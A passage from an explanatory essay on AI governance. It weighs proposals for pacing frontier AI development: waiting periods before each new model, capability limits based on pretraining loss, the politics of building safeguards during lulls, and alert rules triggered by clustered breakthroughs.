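| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
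| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on the share of computing power used to improve capabilities | Rapid self-improvement of AI | About a year |

These estimates come from closely related models, so they don't independently confirm each other. Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges. His figures for the waits assume that the rule applies throughout the period of rapid progress. The figure for the longer wait also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous.

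Delaying the training run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, because Anthropic's other research continues and the run can use whatever the researchers learn in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but even doubling it would give less than a week. The delay still serves its stated purpose, because staff have six more weeks to secure that particular model before its training begins.

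Gould and Bostock report that Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". The control rod in Fermi's reactor changed how many further splittings each splitting caused. A waiting period makes each follow-on improvement take longer without changing how many there are, so it works more like the delayed neutrons that kept Fermi's reaction slow enough to control.

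In Christiano's example, research speeds up with every breakthrough, and the gaps between breakthroughs are 6, 3, 1.5 and 0.75 months. If researchers must wait two months before using each improvement, and keep working with the previous version until then, the gaps become 6, 4, 2.5 and 1.5 months. This doubles the last gap, while a 14-day wait would lengthen it to one month. Even with the two-month wait, safety measures that take three months would still fall behind from the third breakthrough on.

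Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from extremely powerful AI, as he imagines, six waits would add at most 84 days. Lifland is more positive, partly because the experiment gives Anthropic practice, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress and an agreement with China. Larsen and Dean likewise expect the year gained by their cap to be too short, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

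### Limits on how capable models become

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed a different approach on 30 November 2026. It would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Downes (2026) quotes both principles and dismisses them as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is fair unless the safeguards have to meet a real standard.

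It also needs a way to measure capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and raising that probability to one in five lowers the perplexity to 5. Lower perplexity therefore means better prediction. The logarithm of perplexity is called *loss*.

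In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes a plan in which companies would each adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Unlike the tests that models keep outgrowing, perplexity, which is calculated from loss, has tracked progress well for years. It also includes the effect of better algorithms, so a company couldn't avoid the limit just by training more efficiently.

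Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, shares the aim and has published his company's figures, but he objects to basing a limit on loss. He says that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could manipulate it, and that such a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and does not affect the measure.

Two OpenAI models illustrate the first objection. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would not have distinguished between the two models, and would have missed one of the largest changes in recent AI.

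Laws can have the same weakness. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, noted that governments were basing rules on the size of pretraining just as companies were finding other ways to improve their models. A limit on one input slows the breakthroughs that depend on it and gives companies a reason to look for breakthroughs that don't.

This matters especially for clusters. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. If companies used a pause in pretraining to find better methods, as Anthropic warns they could, several improvements might be ready when the pause ended. Limits on loss would have to come with limits on that research, or at least with measurements of finished models.

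### Building during a pause

If bursts share a cause and then run out, the pause between them is the natural time to build safety measures. Researchers can study the last burst without dealing with a new breakthrough every month, and governments can hire experts, write rules and replace old equipment.

Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argues that politics works against this plan. When progress slows, politicians see fewer alarming new abilities and lose interest. Companies press them to remove restrictions that might delay a recovery. People who warned of rapid progress seem to have raised a false alarm, so their later warnings carry less weight. Support for preparation could be at its lowest just before progress speeds up again.

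The next burst could become more dangerous during a pause. Computers keep getting cheaper, so a new method would have far more computing power available. Leicht asks readers to imagine that language models had arrived when computing was a hundred times more cost-efficient. They would have improved much faster, leaving less time to assess them or pass laws. People would also adopt the next generation of AI more quickly. Early chatbots had plenty of faults, but few people depended on them. A faulty new system could spread within weeks through products that millions of people already use.

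The argument about computing power is convincing, since the industry would still want chips for the AI products it already sells. The political argument is harder to judge because the pause Leicht had in mind did not arrive. Progress accelerated soon after he wrote, and by late 2026 its speed was driving demands for regulation. That fits his claim that attention follows visible progress, but nobody has yet seen how the present political interest would hold up in a year with little visible progress.

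Governments could protect themselves by making the main decisions during a burst and carrying them out during the pause that follows. Even then, time would be short. Most of the proposed SAFE AI Act, for example, would take effect only after 18 months, three quarters of a two-year pause. This work would also be hard to sustain on funding that expires when attention fades.

A deliberate pause has similar problems. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to stop AI development and then resume it in a worse position. He prefers to slow development when institutions can't keep up and speed it up when they can. Speeding up would then be less sudden than restarting after a pause, but chips and better methods could still accumulate during slow periods.

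### Raising readiness after the first breakthrough

Because breakthroughs come in bursts, a company could raise its readiness for three months after every major breakthrough and restart the three months if another one arrives. During that time it could test its models monthly instead of quarterly, restrict access to the newest ones and keep staff free to drop other work. This rule applies whether breakthroughs trigger one another or share a cause, since in both cases a second one is more likely soon after the first.

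The team can test the rule by comparing the share of time it spends on alert with the share of breakthroughs that arrive during an alert. If the two are equal, the rule works no better than choosing the alert months at random.

| How breakthroughs arrive | Time on alert | Breakthroughs that arrive during an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, one a year | 22% | 22% |
| One independent breakthrough a year, and each breakthrough sets off 0.8 others after a month on average | 34% | 86% |
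| The same, but the others take two years on average | About 70% | Slightly over 70% |

The rule works very well if follow-on breakthroughs come quickly, but it is worthless if breakthroughs are independent. If follow-ons take years, the cascades overlap so much that breakthroughs arrive almost at random, and the team spends most of its time on alert for hardly any benefit.

Even in the best case, when breakthroughs have quick follow-ons, about 36% of alerts are false alarms that end without a second breakthrough, compared with 78% if breakthroughs are independent. For an alert to be worth its cost, the damage it prevents when a second breakthrough does come must be at least 1.6 times that cost with quick follow-ons, or about 4.5 times if breakthroughs are independent. In the independent case, a permanent increase in readiness would be just as good a use of the money.

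Katja Grace (2026) thinks the possible damage is much greater than that, and argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little. If she is right, a team should accept many false alarms. But people may stop responding to repeated alarms, which a comparison of single decisions can miss. This is Leicht's worry about crying wolf, and it is a good reason to use modest measures first and save drastic ones for stronger evidence.

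What triggers an alert matters just as much. Records on machine learning tasks tend to cluster, but most are small refinements. New records on the Epoch Capabilities Index typically come 53 days apart, so if each one started a three-month alert, the alert would almost never end. A sensible trigger would be a new dangerous ability or a jump well beyond the trend, although the evidence that such large advances cluster is weaker.

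Outsiders may also raise their readiness too late, because companies often hold results back and the first public breakthrough can come midway through a burst of unpublished ones. The rule would therefore work best inside the companies, or in a government agency that the companies had to inform as soon as they made a discovery.

### Preparing for the wrong capability

The main objection to preparing early is that people may prepare for the wrong thing. Leicht gives the example of some early AI safety researchers, who worried about machines that would single-mindedly maximise a simple goal. Deep learning systems do not seem to work that way, but it is very hard to see how they reach their decisions, a problem that simpler systems didn't have. He warns that today's methods for understanding and training language models may not transfer to whatever comes next.

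The objection is strongest against the cascade view, under which protection must be finished before anyone has built the systems it is meant for. It is weaker against the gradual view, because developers can learn what to protect against from weaker versions of a system. If a new learning method replaced language models, as Byrnes expects, years of work on monitoring written reasoning could become useless in a few months.

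However, a team's preparation is less likely to be entirely wasted when breakthroughs come in clusters. Suppose ten dangerous abilities are equally likely to arrive next, and a team has prepared for three of them. It has a 30% chance of being ready for the first breakthrough. If five different abilities arrive in a cluster, the team has a 92% chance of being ready for at least one. On average it would be ready for 1.5 of the five, which would leave it more time to work on the rest.

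The team can improve those odds by working on measures that help against many abilities. Better protection for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) makes them harder to steal, whatever the model can do. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models can look for dangers that nobody had listed. Leicht recommends giving regulators the expertise, access and tools to understand new kinds of AI, instead of writing narrow rules for the current kind.

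General preparation has limits too. An expert regulator can't supply a new encryption standard in a month, and well-protected weights don't help if the company itself uses a model it can't control. Preparing for a specific danger is most worthwhile when the response takes years and the danger is already fairly clear, as with the threat quantum computers pose to old encryption. When a response takes days or weeks, waiting to see which ability arrives is less risky.
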